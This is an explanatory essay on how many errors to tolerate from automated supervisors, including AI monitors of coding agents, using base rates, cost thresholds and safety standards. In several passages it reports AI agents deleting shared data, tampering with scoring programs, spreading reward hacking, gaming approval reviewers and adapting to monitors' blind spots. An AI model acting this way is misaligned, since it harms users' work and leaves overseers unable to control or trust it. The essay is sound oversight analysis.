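# How much error to tolerate from automated systems that supervise other automated systems

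## What it means for one machine to supervise another

Automated supervision is the use of one automated system to check what another does. A simple case is a coding agent, an AI model that writes software for a person by proposing commands for the computer to run, such as opening a file, installing a package or deleting a folder. Before the computer runs a risky command, a second model examines it alongside the person's instructions and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work within a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected the ones that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. A second model should block that command, because the user may have meant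 only the copies on their own machine and the deletion was irreversible.

The second model here is the supervisor, and the coding agent is the supervised system. A supervisor that is itself an AI model is also called a monitor. Older, simpler supervisors do similar work. Brokers use software to reject faulty orders from trading programs, and platforms use software to screen uploads, some of which come from bots. All of these supervisors make mistakes, so whoever runs one has to decide how many mistakes, and which kinds, to tolerate.

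### The two errors and the base rate

A violation is any action that the applicable rules forbid, whether those rules come from a user's instructions, a broker's credit limit or a statute. A supervisor can let a violation through (a false negative, or miss) or flag or block a harmless action (a false positive, or false alarm). The table below sorts 100,000 actions by whether each was a violation and how the supervisor treated it. In this example, 800 of the actions are violations, and the supervisor catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of harmless actions.

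| | Supervisor flags | Supervisor lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 720 (correct catches) | 80 (false negatives) | 800 |
| Harmless action | 992 (false positives) | 98,208 (correct passes) | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,712 | 98,288 | 100,000 |

In this table, the miss rate is the share of violations that the supervisor fails to flag, 80 out of 800, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, 992 out of 99,200, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are violations, 0.8%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are violations, 720 out of 1,712, or about 42%. More than half of the flagged actions are therefore harmless, even though the supervisor flags only 1% of harmless actions.

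The low precision comes from the base rate. Harmless actions outnumber violations by 124 to 1, and 1% of a very large group can easily exceed 90% of a small one. Writing *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

Now suppose that only one action in 10,000 is a violation and the supervisor is unchanged. Among 100,000 actions, it catches nine of the 10 violations and also flags about 1,000 harmless actions. Precision drops to about 1%, and a person who investigated every alarm would check more than a hundred for each real violation they found.

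Stefan Axelsson, a computer engineer at Chalmers University in Sweden, applied this arithmetic to automated security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would fall only to about 58%. If the false-positive rate instead rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson thought people would then stop responding to alarms. When violations are rare, precision therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the miss rate. Axelsson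 acknowledged that the traffic and break-in figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds for any base rate of roughly that size.

Laboratory tests can make a detector look more precise than it would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision between 0.97 and 0.99 for detectors tested on a set of AI agent runs of which 87% had failed. It also calculates precision at more plausible failure rates. With the same detector, catching 63% of failures with a false-positive rate of 10%, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. A precision figure is close to meaningless without the base rate of failure, so a buyer of monitoring software would do better to ask for the false-positive and false-negative rates and supply the base rate from their own traffic.

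### Where base rates come from

That base rate depends heavily on which system is being supervised. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which includes tampering with the program that scores the work and overstepping a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. In the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, with reports dated six days apart in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

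The supervisor from the table would perform very differently depending on which of these models it supervised. In the figures below, the supervisor judges each run as a whole, and the one-in-10,000 case is included for comparison.

| Base rate | Violations caught, per 100,000 | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | 56,520 | 6,280 | 372 | 99% |
| 0.8% | 720 | 80 | 992 | 42% |
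| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 | 1% |

When the supervisor monitors the worst model, nearly all its alarms are genuine, but it misses 6,280 violations. It misses few violations by the best model, but most of its alarms are false. An operator who replaced one model with the other and kept the same supervisor would therefore change which type of error is the main problem.

Gray Swan's percentages, however, are averages over 25 test scenarios, not base rates for ordinary traffic. Much everyday work presumably gives an agent no occasion to cheat, in which case real base rates would be lower. The rate also depends on whether violations are counted per run or per action. If a typical run contains 100 actions and a cheating run contains a single forbidden one, a rate of 0.8% per run becomes one violation in 12,500 actions, which is close to the bottom row of the table. False-alarm rates rise when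 converted from actions to runs. A supervisor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of each other, will interrupt about 63% of harmless 100-action runs at least once.

How often agents break rules depends on the task as well as the model. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting when agents will break safety rules, reports violations in 2 of 67 test runs that involved debugging code and in all 100 that combined research with communication. The behavior of nearby agents can matter just as much. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. For the supervisor in the table, an alarm about an agent with a cheating neighbor would be right almost 99% of the time, and an alarm about any other agent about 65% of the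 time. Because violations cluster in this way, an average base rate is a poor guide to whether a particular alarm is right.

Measuring the base rate is somewhat circular, because researchers often need a supervisor to do it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations at scale. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. Since the monitor could still miss cases, the institute treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

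### Three settings

Financial firms have the longest experience with machines supervising other machines, and the clearest example is the pre-trade control. When a trading program generates an order, the broker's software checks its price, its size and the customer's credit before the order reaches the exchange, with no person involved. The rule is usually a numerical limit, so the software seldom errs about whether an order exceeds it. Its errors arise because a fixed limit is a crude way to tell a malfunctioning program from a large but intentional trade. Bank monitoring is a less clear example because the software judges a customer's conduct. It scans payments for signs of money laundering or fraud and sends alerts to analysts. Payroll systems and other programs now initiate many of the payments, but the bank still suspects the person or company behind them.

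Content moderation is also mostly a judgment about people. Platforms run classifiers, programs that score how likely a post or image is to break a rule, and remove or restrict what scores too high. Bots and bulk-upload tools supply some of the material, and AI models generate a growing share of it, so moderation is closer to one machine supervising another than it was a decade ago. But many of the rules depend on meaning, such as whether a sentence is a threat or a joke, or whether a photograph of violence is news. Careful human reviewers can disagree about such cases, so the number of false positives depends on whose judgment the platform takes as correct.

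With AI agents, both the supervisor and the supervised system are machines, and the supervisor may see a very large share of what the other does. Some monitors check commands before they run, as in the opening example, and others check finished work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company by October 2025. As in content moderation, violations can be hard to identify because they often depend on what somebody meant. Deleting branches, for example, can be routine or a serious mistake, depending on what the user wanted.

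Error rates do not carry over directly from one setting to another, partly because each setting counts different things. A broker counts orders, a bank counts payments or customers, a platform counts posts, and the developer of an agent may count either actions or runs. Errors are also easier to discover in some settings than in others. A faulty order that slips past a broker's controls tends to show up quickly as a loss, while a bank that lets laundered money through may never find out. False alarms harm different parties too, since a customer has a grievance when an account is frozen, but a coding agent has none when its command is blocked. All the settings share the same arithmetic and the need to choose between missing errors and raising false alarms. Bank monitoring and content moderation also have long records of large-scale error, which monitors of AI agents are only beginning to accumulate.

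### When both sides are machines

Volume is the most obvious difference from human supervision. At 100,000 code changes a day, a false-positive rate of 1% per change would produce up to 1,000 false alarms daily. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. All but 720 stayed inside a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval. A second agent reviewed those 720 and denied seven. A supervisor with a 1% false-positive rate would have denied about seven even if all 720 had been harmless, so one cannot tell from the number of denials alone whether the reviewer stopped anything dangerous.

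A false alarm may do much less harm, though, when a machine receives it. Axelsson worried about a security officer who learns to ignore the alarm. In OpenAI's snapshot, the coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If the four were false alarms, they used some computing time but didn't take up anyone's attention. Low precision is easier to tolerate when a machine handles the alarms, at least while the agent has another way to do the job.

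Speed limits how much checking people can do. A trading program can send many orders before a person reads the first alert, and a coding agent that must wait for approval every few minutes is much less useful. People also tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a company study in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but these limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session.

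The same steadiness makes a supervisor repeat its mistakes. Suppose a supervisor misses 10% of violations and an agent attempts one kind of violation five times. If the misses are random, all five attempts get through in one case in 100,000. If the supervisor instead always misses one kind of violation in ten and always catches the rest, all five get through in one case in ten, even though the average miss rate is the same. Real supervisors fall somewhere between these extremes, but when the same software runs in thousands of places at once, its blind spots are present in all of them. The same is true of recurring faults in a supervised system.

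Finally, the supervised system may adapt to the supervisor. Money launderers and spammers have always done this, and the people who write trading programs can adjust them to a broker's limits. An AI agent can adapt during a task without a person deciding that it should. Trębacz and colleagues note that developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. OpenAI therefore watches for attempts to game the reviewer and halts the agent after repeated denials. Blocking one violation does not necessarily discourage another. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. A miss rate that a developer measures before release can be too low once the agent, or a group of agents, has some experience of what gets through.

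## Choosing a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Most supervisors give each action a suspicion score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. If the operator can estimate even roughly the costs of a missed violation and a false alarm, a few lines of arithmetic give the threshold with the lowest total cost.

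### The expected-cost rule

Suppose an action has probability $p$ of being a violation, given everything the supervisor can observe about it. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, each compared with treating the same action correctly. A flag is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting the action through is a mistake with probability $p$, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

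$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the supervisor should flag any action that is at least 50% likely to be harmful. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats a missed computer attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 1/11, or about 9%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the supervisor should flag some actions that are almost 98% likely to be harmless.

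Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In the paper's example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but for a $1,000 payment the threshold falls to about 4%. For very large payments it approaches 2%, because the bank is risking 50 times what it could earn.

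The formula changes slightly when a flag sends the action to a reviewer, because a review takes the same time whether or not the action turns out to be a violation. *Act or Escalate?*, a paper on when language models should hand off a decision, proves that the threshold in this case is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. The difference is negligible when a miss costs 50 times as much as a review, but when it costs only twice as much, the threshold is 50% instead of 33%.

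*Act or Escalate?* (2026) also proves that misjudged probabilities raise the expected cost, and that larger misjudgments in either direction raise it more. The rule therefore needs calibrated scores, meaning that about two in 100 actions with a score of 2% should be violations. Many detectors' scores are not calibrated. Chowdhury and Tanvir fit a correction to the raw scores before comparing them with the threshold. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme, and recommends finding its best threshold by testing on real data. The same method suits an AI monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 10, because nobody knows what probability a rating of 7 represents until someone checks how often actions with that rating are violations.

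### Separating the evidence from the base rate

The probability $p$ combines what the supervisor sees in one action with how common violations are in general. It is often useful to separate them. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence alone: how many times more probable the observed behavior would be if the action were a violation than if it were harmless. Efendi, Dulek and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, derive the corresponding threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing and $b$ is the base rate, the supervisor should flag an action when

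$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and one action in 1,000 is a violation. The right-hand side is then 1/50 × 999, or about 20, so the evidence must be about 20 times as likely in a violation as in a harmless action. Suppose the supervisor notices a coding agent deleting files outside its project folder, which happens in 10% of violations. If it also happens in 0.5% of harmless actions, the ratio is 20 and the case is borderline. If it happens in 1% of harmless actions, the ratio is only 10 and the supervisor should let the action through.

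This threshold depends heavily on the base rate. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, the supervisor should flag an action only when the evidence is at least 200 times likelier under a violation than under honest work. In Gray Swan's tests, the worst model cheated in 62.8% of its runs. With the same error costs, a supervisor should flag every one of those runs unless the evidence is at least 84 times likelier under honest work than under cheating.

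The separation also prevents a common mistake with detectors trained on artificial data, which is taking their probabilities at face value. Suppose that half the training examples were violations, and the detector gives an action a 90% probability of being one, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. Elkan gives the formula for converting such a probability to a new base rate, assuming that nothing else about the violations or the harmless actions has changed. At one violation in 1,000, the 90% becomes 0.9%, which is below the 2% threshold. The detector's original probability would have to exceed 95% to justify a flag.

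### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the supervisor's ability at every possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate, and the vertical axis is the catch rate, which is one minus the miss rate. A very high threshold puts the supervisor at the bottom left, where it flags nothing, and a very low one puts it at the top right, where it flags everything. A good supervisor's curve rises steeply at the left because the supervisor can catch most violations with few false alarms.

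The costs of the two errors and the base rate determine which point on the curve to choose. In the worked case, a million actions include 1,000 violations and 999,000 harmless actions. Lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate rises by 0.1 percentage points adds 999 false alarms. Since a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the change is worth making only if it catches at least 20 more violations, which would raise the catch rate by two percentage points. The operator should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the slope of the curve falls to 20, which is also the likelihood ratio above.

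Conversely, any threshold is the best one for some ratio of costs, as Smits (2010) observes in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, so an operator who refuses to state a ratio implies one anyway. Smits was writing about medical tests, where researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. This index weights a miss and a false alarm equally only when half the cases are positive. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it treats one miss as equivalent to 999 false alarms.

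Developers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless action. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The area is a poor guide to performance at any one threshold because it gives weight to false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal computations to predict whether the agent will follow a malicious instruction in its input. The area was 0.92 across individual runs. Gao then grouped the runs into cases of up to ten attempts and set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. The monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained a violation. The sample is small, but catching none of 38 makes a true catch rate much above 8%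 unlikely.

In a separate exploratory test, Gao optimized a monitor only for false-positive rates up to 10%. The area under its full curve fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its catch rate under a 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A buyer who compared the two monitors by area would have rejected the one that performed better under that limit. The technique is not reliable, however, because a version optimized for a 5% limit did worse than the original.

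### Capping one error

An operator who cannot estimate the harm from each error, or does not know the base rate, can limit the rate of one error and minimize the other. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson rule. Usually the operator limits the false-positive rate, say to 1%, and chooses the threshold that catches the most violations within that limit. Such a limit is easy to audit and to write into a regulation.

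Choosing a threshold from the costs of the two errors does not require a different detector. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, ranking cases by likelihood ratio is optimal whether the goal is to limit either error or to minimize expected cost, and only the cut-off differs. Engineers can therefore improve the ranking before managers agree on the costs.

Limiting misses instead can cause very many false alarms. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested an automated guard on 125 commands that a coding agent might issue, most of them chosen to be difficult. To miss none of the dangerous commands, the guard had to flag about 100% of the safe ones, so it effectively stopped distinguishing between the two.

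A limit on false alarms must also specify what it applies to, because false alarms add up across detectors that run side by side, just as they do over the actions in a run. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, gives the example of seven detectors, each with a 10% limit on false alarms, that together send 47% of cases to review. Its remedy is to combine the detectors' scores and apply the limit to the final decision.

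Even a well-specified limit can fail in use. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10%, but on new cases they produced 18.7% and 20%. The number of false alarms the operator implicitly accepts for each catch also changes with the base rate. If violations become ten times rarer, a 1% limit permits the same number of false alarms for a tenth as many catches, or ten times as many false alarms per catch. Someone should revisit the limit when that happens.

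### Letting review capacity set the rate

Many operators start from the number of flags their staff can review. Suppose a company can review 500 flags a day and its agents take a million actions a day. If violations are very rare, nearly all the flags will be false alarms, so the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.05%. The supervisor in the introductory example, with a rate of 1%, would produce 20 times as many flags as the staff could review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues that operators do choose thresholds this way. They set the false-positive rate to match review capacity and have no target for precision.

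The shortcut fails when violations are more common. At one violation in 1,000, a million actions contain 1,000 violations, and even a perfect supervisor would need twice the available reviews. Review capacity also falls as reviewers tire, an effect Turan simulates.

Review capacity is also a spending decision. The company can check whether it has enough by sampling actions just below the threshold. If 10% of them are violations and a miss costs as much as 50 reviews, each additional review prevents an expected loss equal to the cost of five reviews, and the company should hire more reviewers. If only one in 1,000 is a violation, the company is already reviewing too much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that large software organizations were short of review capacity before agents began to write code, so a threshold based on current staffing may reflect an old shortage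 more than any judgment about risk.

### Scores too coarse for the budget

A supervisor may be unable to get its false alarm rate as low as capacity requires. Pramod and colleagues asked AI monitors to score suspicion from 1 to 10, and for most models they averaged five scores. Either way, the highest possible score is 10. If 3% of harmless cases receive it, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of harmless cases. The researchers call this minimum the saturation floor. To meet a limit of 0.05%, a monitor must give its top score to no more than five harmless actions in 10,000.

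The lowest false-positive rate available to a monitor can be very high. The researchers allowed a rate of 10%, but on one set of transcripts two of their monitors could get no lower than 63% and 86%. The harmless transcripts in that set contained a malicious instruction that the agent had declined to follow. The two monitors' prompts focused on the intent or goal of the conversation, and many of these transcripts received the top score. With a prompt focused on the agent's own actions, the same underlying model caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% limit. A finer scoring scale would probably have done little for the original prompts, because they didn't focus on what the agent did.

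Reviewing a random sample of the actions tied at the top score can bring the false-positive rate below the lowest rate a threshold alone can reach. Suppose that 1% of harmless actions receive the top score, producing about 10,000 flags in a million actions, and the company can review 500. Reviewing a random 5% of those flags reduces the effective false-positive rate to 0.05%. Efendi and colleagues show that random choice among tied cases can meet any limit exactly. But it reduces the catch rate in the same proportion. If 80% of violations receive the top score, reviewers will see only 4% of all violations. Finding a further way to rank the tied cases would be much better.

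### Who bears each cost

The expected-cost rule finds the best threshold for whoever supplies the costs, usually the firm that runs the supervisor. Suppose a miss costs society as a whole 50 times as much as a false alarm, but the firm bears only a tenth of the cost of a miss and the full cost of a false alarm. The firm's best threshold is then 17%, while society's is 2%. The firm's threshold can also be too low, if others bear much of the cost of false alarms. In Elkan's example, the $20 is what an annoyed customer costs the bank, but a customer who cannot pay for an urgent repair may lose far more.

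The obvious response is to make the firm bear the costs. The United Kingdom has tried this with authorized push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. In October 2024, mandatory refunds for eligible victims replaced a voluntary code, and the sending and receiving firms now share the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Each pays half, on losses of up to £85,000 (Payment Expert, 2026).

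In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator published an independent evaluation, by Frontier Economics, of the UK's policy of reimbursing victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the evaluation found that losses had fallen by £73 million a year and that there were about 35,000 fewer scams. Which?, a consumer group that had campaigned for the policy's financial incentives, credits them for the reduction in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Critics quoted by Payment Expert call the policy little more than an "expensive refund mechanism." The fall in the number of scams counts against this criticism, because only moving money from banks to victims would not have prevented any scams.

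However, none of these figures measures how many legitimate payments the firms delayed or refused. A rule that makes firms pay for misses gives them a reason to lower their thresholds, and much of the harm from the extra false alarms falls on their customers. To make a firm's best threshold match society's, a regulator would have to make the firm pay for both errors, for example by requiring compensation for wrongly blocked payments. Splitting the refund weakens the incentive to lower the threshold. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm and the sending bank pays half the cost of a miss, its best threshold is about 4% instead of 2%.

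### Misses with no agreed price

People can roughly agree on the cost of a fraudulent card payment, but they are unlikely to agree on the cost of an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers. Calculating a threshold may then seem arbitrary, because the result depends on a made-up number.

Medical researchers face a similar problem, because patients differ in how much they fear a missed cancer compared with an unnecessary biopsy. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) therefore test a range of risk thresholds. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The researchers judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. Across that range, using their statistical model to decide who should have a biopsy did better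 than giving one to everyone or to no one, so doctors could use the model without settling on exactly how much worse a missed cancer is.

The same test works for the supervisor in the introductory example, which missed 80 of 800 violations and raised 992 false alarms in 100,000 actions. Using it is better than having no supervisor if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than flagging every action if a miss is less than about 1,200 times as bad. People whose estimates of this ratio differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore agree to use the supervisor. They will still prefer different thresholds, but they will disagree only about whether to flag actions whose probability of being a violation falls between those thresholds.

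Setting a separate threshold for each level of severity narrows the disagreement further. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a threshold is an economic quantity and that any system that cannot adjust it as the stakes rise is badly built. Turan counts a miss as equal to 5 false alarms if the action needed approval, and to 50 if the guard should have blocked it. The table adds a third, much more serious class and uses an assumed violation rate of one action in 1,000 for each class.

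| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above this probability | Likelihood ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 200 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the supervisor should flag an action even when the evidence is neutral. The operator is then no longer relying on the supervisor's judgment, and may find it simpler to require approval for every action of that kind or to remove the agent's ability to take it. With Turan's costs, the lowest-cost policy on the 125 test commands was also to flag almost everything. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio was a choice and that a lower one would change the result. The base rate probably mattered as much, because two-thirds of the test commands needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work.

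### Harms that can be undone

Assigning a single level of harm to each type of violation leaves out whether the damage can be undone. If the monitor misses an agent deleting a folder that has a backup, someone has to spend time restoring the files. If it misses an agent sending confidential data to a stranger, nobody can recall the data, as Pramod and colleagues point out.

The operator can include the chance of restoring a deleted folder from a backup in the cost of a miss. Suppose that losing a folder permanently is as bad as 500 false alarms, that restoring it is as bad as 5, and that the backup works 98% of the time. The expected cost of a miss is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 500, or about 15 false alarms, and the threshold is about 6%. Without the backup, the threshold is 0.2%. Improving the backups can therefore reduce false alarms without any change to the supervisor. The operator has to set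 the cost according to the circumstances as well as the command, since deleting the same folder is a minor matter on one machine and a disaster on another.

Timing matters for the same reason. A flag raised an hour late may be almost as useful as an immediate one if the mistake is reversible, but it is much less useful after a data leak. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. False alarms also vary in how much harm they do. If a customer is innocent, delaying their payment for ten minutes and closing their account are both false positives, but closing the account should require much stronger evidence.

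### When reviewers disagree

All these calculations assume that an action either is or isn't a violation, but reviewers often disagree about which. Researchers measure reviewers' agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than the raw percentage of agreement. In an example from Jarmak, two graders agree on 90% of cases, but both pass nearly everything, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement and kappa is only about 0.44.

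Turan had an AI model judge the 125 commands as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and found agreement between them with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 commands safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. Pramod and colleagues had AI raters mark the message at which each of 40 transcripts became harmful, and the raters chose the same message in 67.5% of the transcripts.

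Some of this disagreement is about how bad each error would be. Turan found the disagreement concentrated in how much risk each reviewer would tolerate. A cautious and a pragmatic reviewer may both think that a command has a 5% chance of causing damage, yet only the cautious one would stop it. The operator can ask reviewers how likely the damage is, decide centrally how bad each error would be, and use the formula to combine these judgments.

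Other disagreements are about what the rule means, as they often are in content moderation. The operator can then treat $p$ as the share of qualified reviewers who would call the action a violation. If one reviewer in three would, the supervisor should flag the action when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and let it through when the two errors are equally bad. The operator can apply the threshold this way, but the error rates remain uncertain. If reviewers disagree about 1% of harmless-looking actions, an operator cannot tell whether the supervisor's false-positive rate is 0.05% or 0.5%.

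## Rules that state the permitted error rate as a number

In most fields, operators choose their own error thresholds, but a few standards and regulations set them. Two well-developed examples are the international standard for industrial safety systems, which limits how often a protective system may fail when it has to act, and the European Union's payment rules, which limit how much fraud a payment firm may let through before it loses a privilege.

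### Safety integrity levels

A chemical reactor can produce heat faster than its cooling system can remove it. Many reactors therefore have a trip, an automatic system that shuts the process down when the temperature or pressure passes a limit. The trip supervises the ordinary control system that runs the reactor.

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, grades protective systems by safety integrity level (SIL). For a system that rarely has to act, the level depends on the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, which is its miss rate on the occasions when it should act. For a system that has to act often or continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour. The testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces the bands for each level from the 2010 edition.

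| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard does not assign a level to any particular machine. The operator has to work it out from the accident rate that society will tolerate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for the low-demand case:

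$$\text{required probability of failure on demand} = \frac{\text{tolerable accidents per year}}{\text{demands per year}}$$

### A worked example for a reactor trip

*Assessing the role of instrumented protective systems in the basis of safety* (Brennan and Harding, 2006) describes a calculation for 15 reactors at a chemical plant in Kirkby, England. The British safety regulator regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year as intolerable for a member of the public. The engineers assumed, pessimistically, that any reactor that burst could kill someone off the site. They allowed each reactor a hundredth of the limit, or one catastrophic failure in a million years, so all 15 together would use 15% of it. There was no official guidance on how to divide the limit among hazards, so the engineers chose the hundredth using their own judgment.

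Each reactor also has a bursting disc, which releases pressure if the trip fails. Brennan and Harding put the disc's probability of failing at 0.01. The trip can therefore fail to stop overheating once in 10,000 years without breaking the limit. If the reactor starts to overheat once in 20 years, the trip's permitted probability of failure is 0.0001 ÷ 0.05, or 0.002, which requires SIL 2.

The required SIL depends heavily on the demand rate. The trip would need SIL 3 if the reactor overheated once in two years, but only SIL 1 if it overheated once in 200 years. Without the bursting disc, the original case would need SIL 4. Under IEC (2003), a related standard for the process industries, operators should avoid relying on a single SIL 4 system where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. They should consider a safer process or additional layers of protection.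 Brennan and Harding saw a similar option at Kirkby, where the company could restrict some reactors to milder reactions instead of upgrading their trips.

Engineers estimate the failure probability from data on component failures and from proof tests, which check whether the trip works. Demands that come once in 20 years are too rare to confirm a probability of 0.002 by observation. If a trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and the operator tests it annually, a fault stays hidden for about six months, and the probability of failure on demand is about 0.005. Testing the same equipment every four months lowers the probability to about 0.0017, which meets the target.

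This arithmetic works for parts that wear out or break at random, but much less well for design mistakes and software bugs, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that the probability of these systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified." But it lets a developer claim the target figure after meeting all the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling such faults. For software, then, a SIL partly indicates that the developer followed a demanding process.

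### Fraud ceilings for online payments

EU law generally requires payment firms to use strong customer authentication, which confirms a payer's identity with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a firm skip this check for a low-risk online payment if the firm's fraud rate is no higher than a set ceiling. The ceiling is lower for larger payments, and payments above €500 do not qualify.

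| Payment of up to | Ceiling for cards | Ceiling for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* also requires the firm's software to check each payment in real time for six warning signs, including abnormal spending, malware and an unusual location. If the software finds any of them, the firm must authenticate the payer in the normal way.

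To calculate its fraud rate, the firm divides the value of fraudulent or unauthorized remote payments by the value of all remote payments of the same type over a rolling 90 days. It cannot subtract money it later recovers. Suppose a firm handles €100 million in remote card payments over 90 days, of which €50,000 is fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it may use the exemption only for card payments of up to €250.

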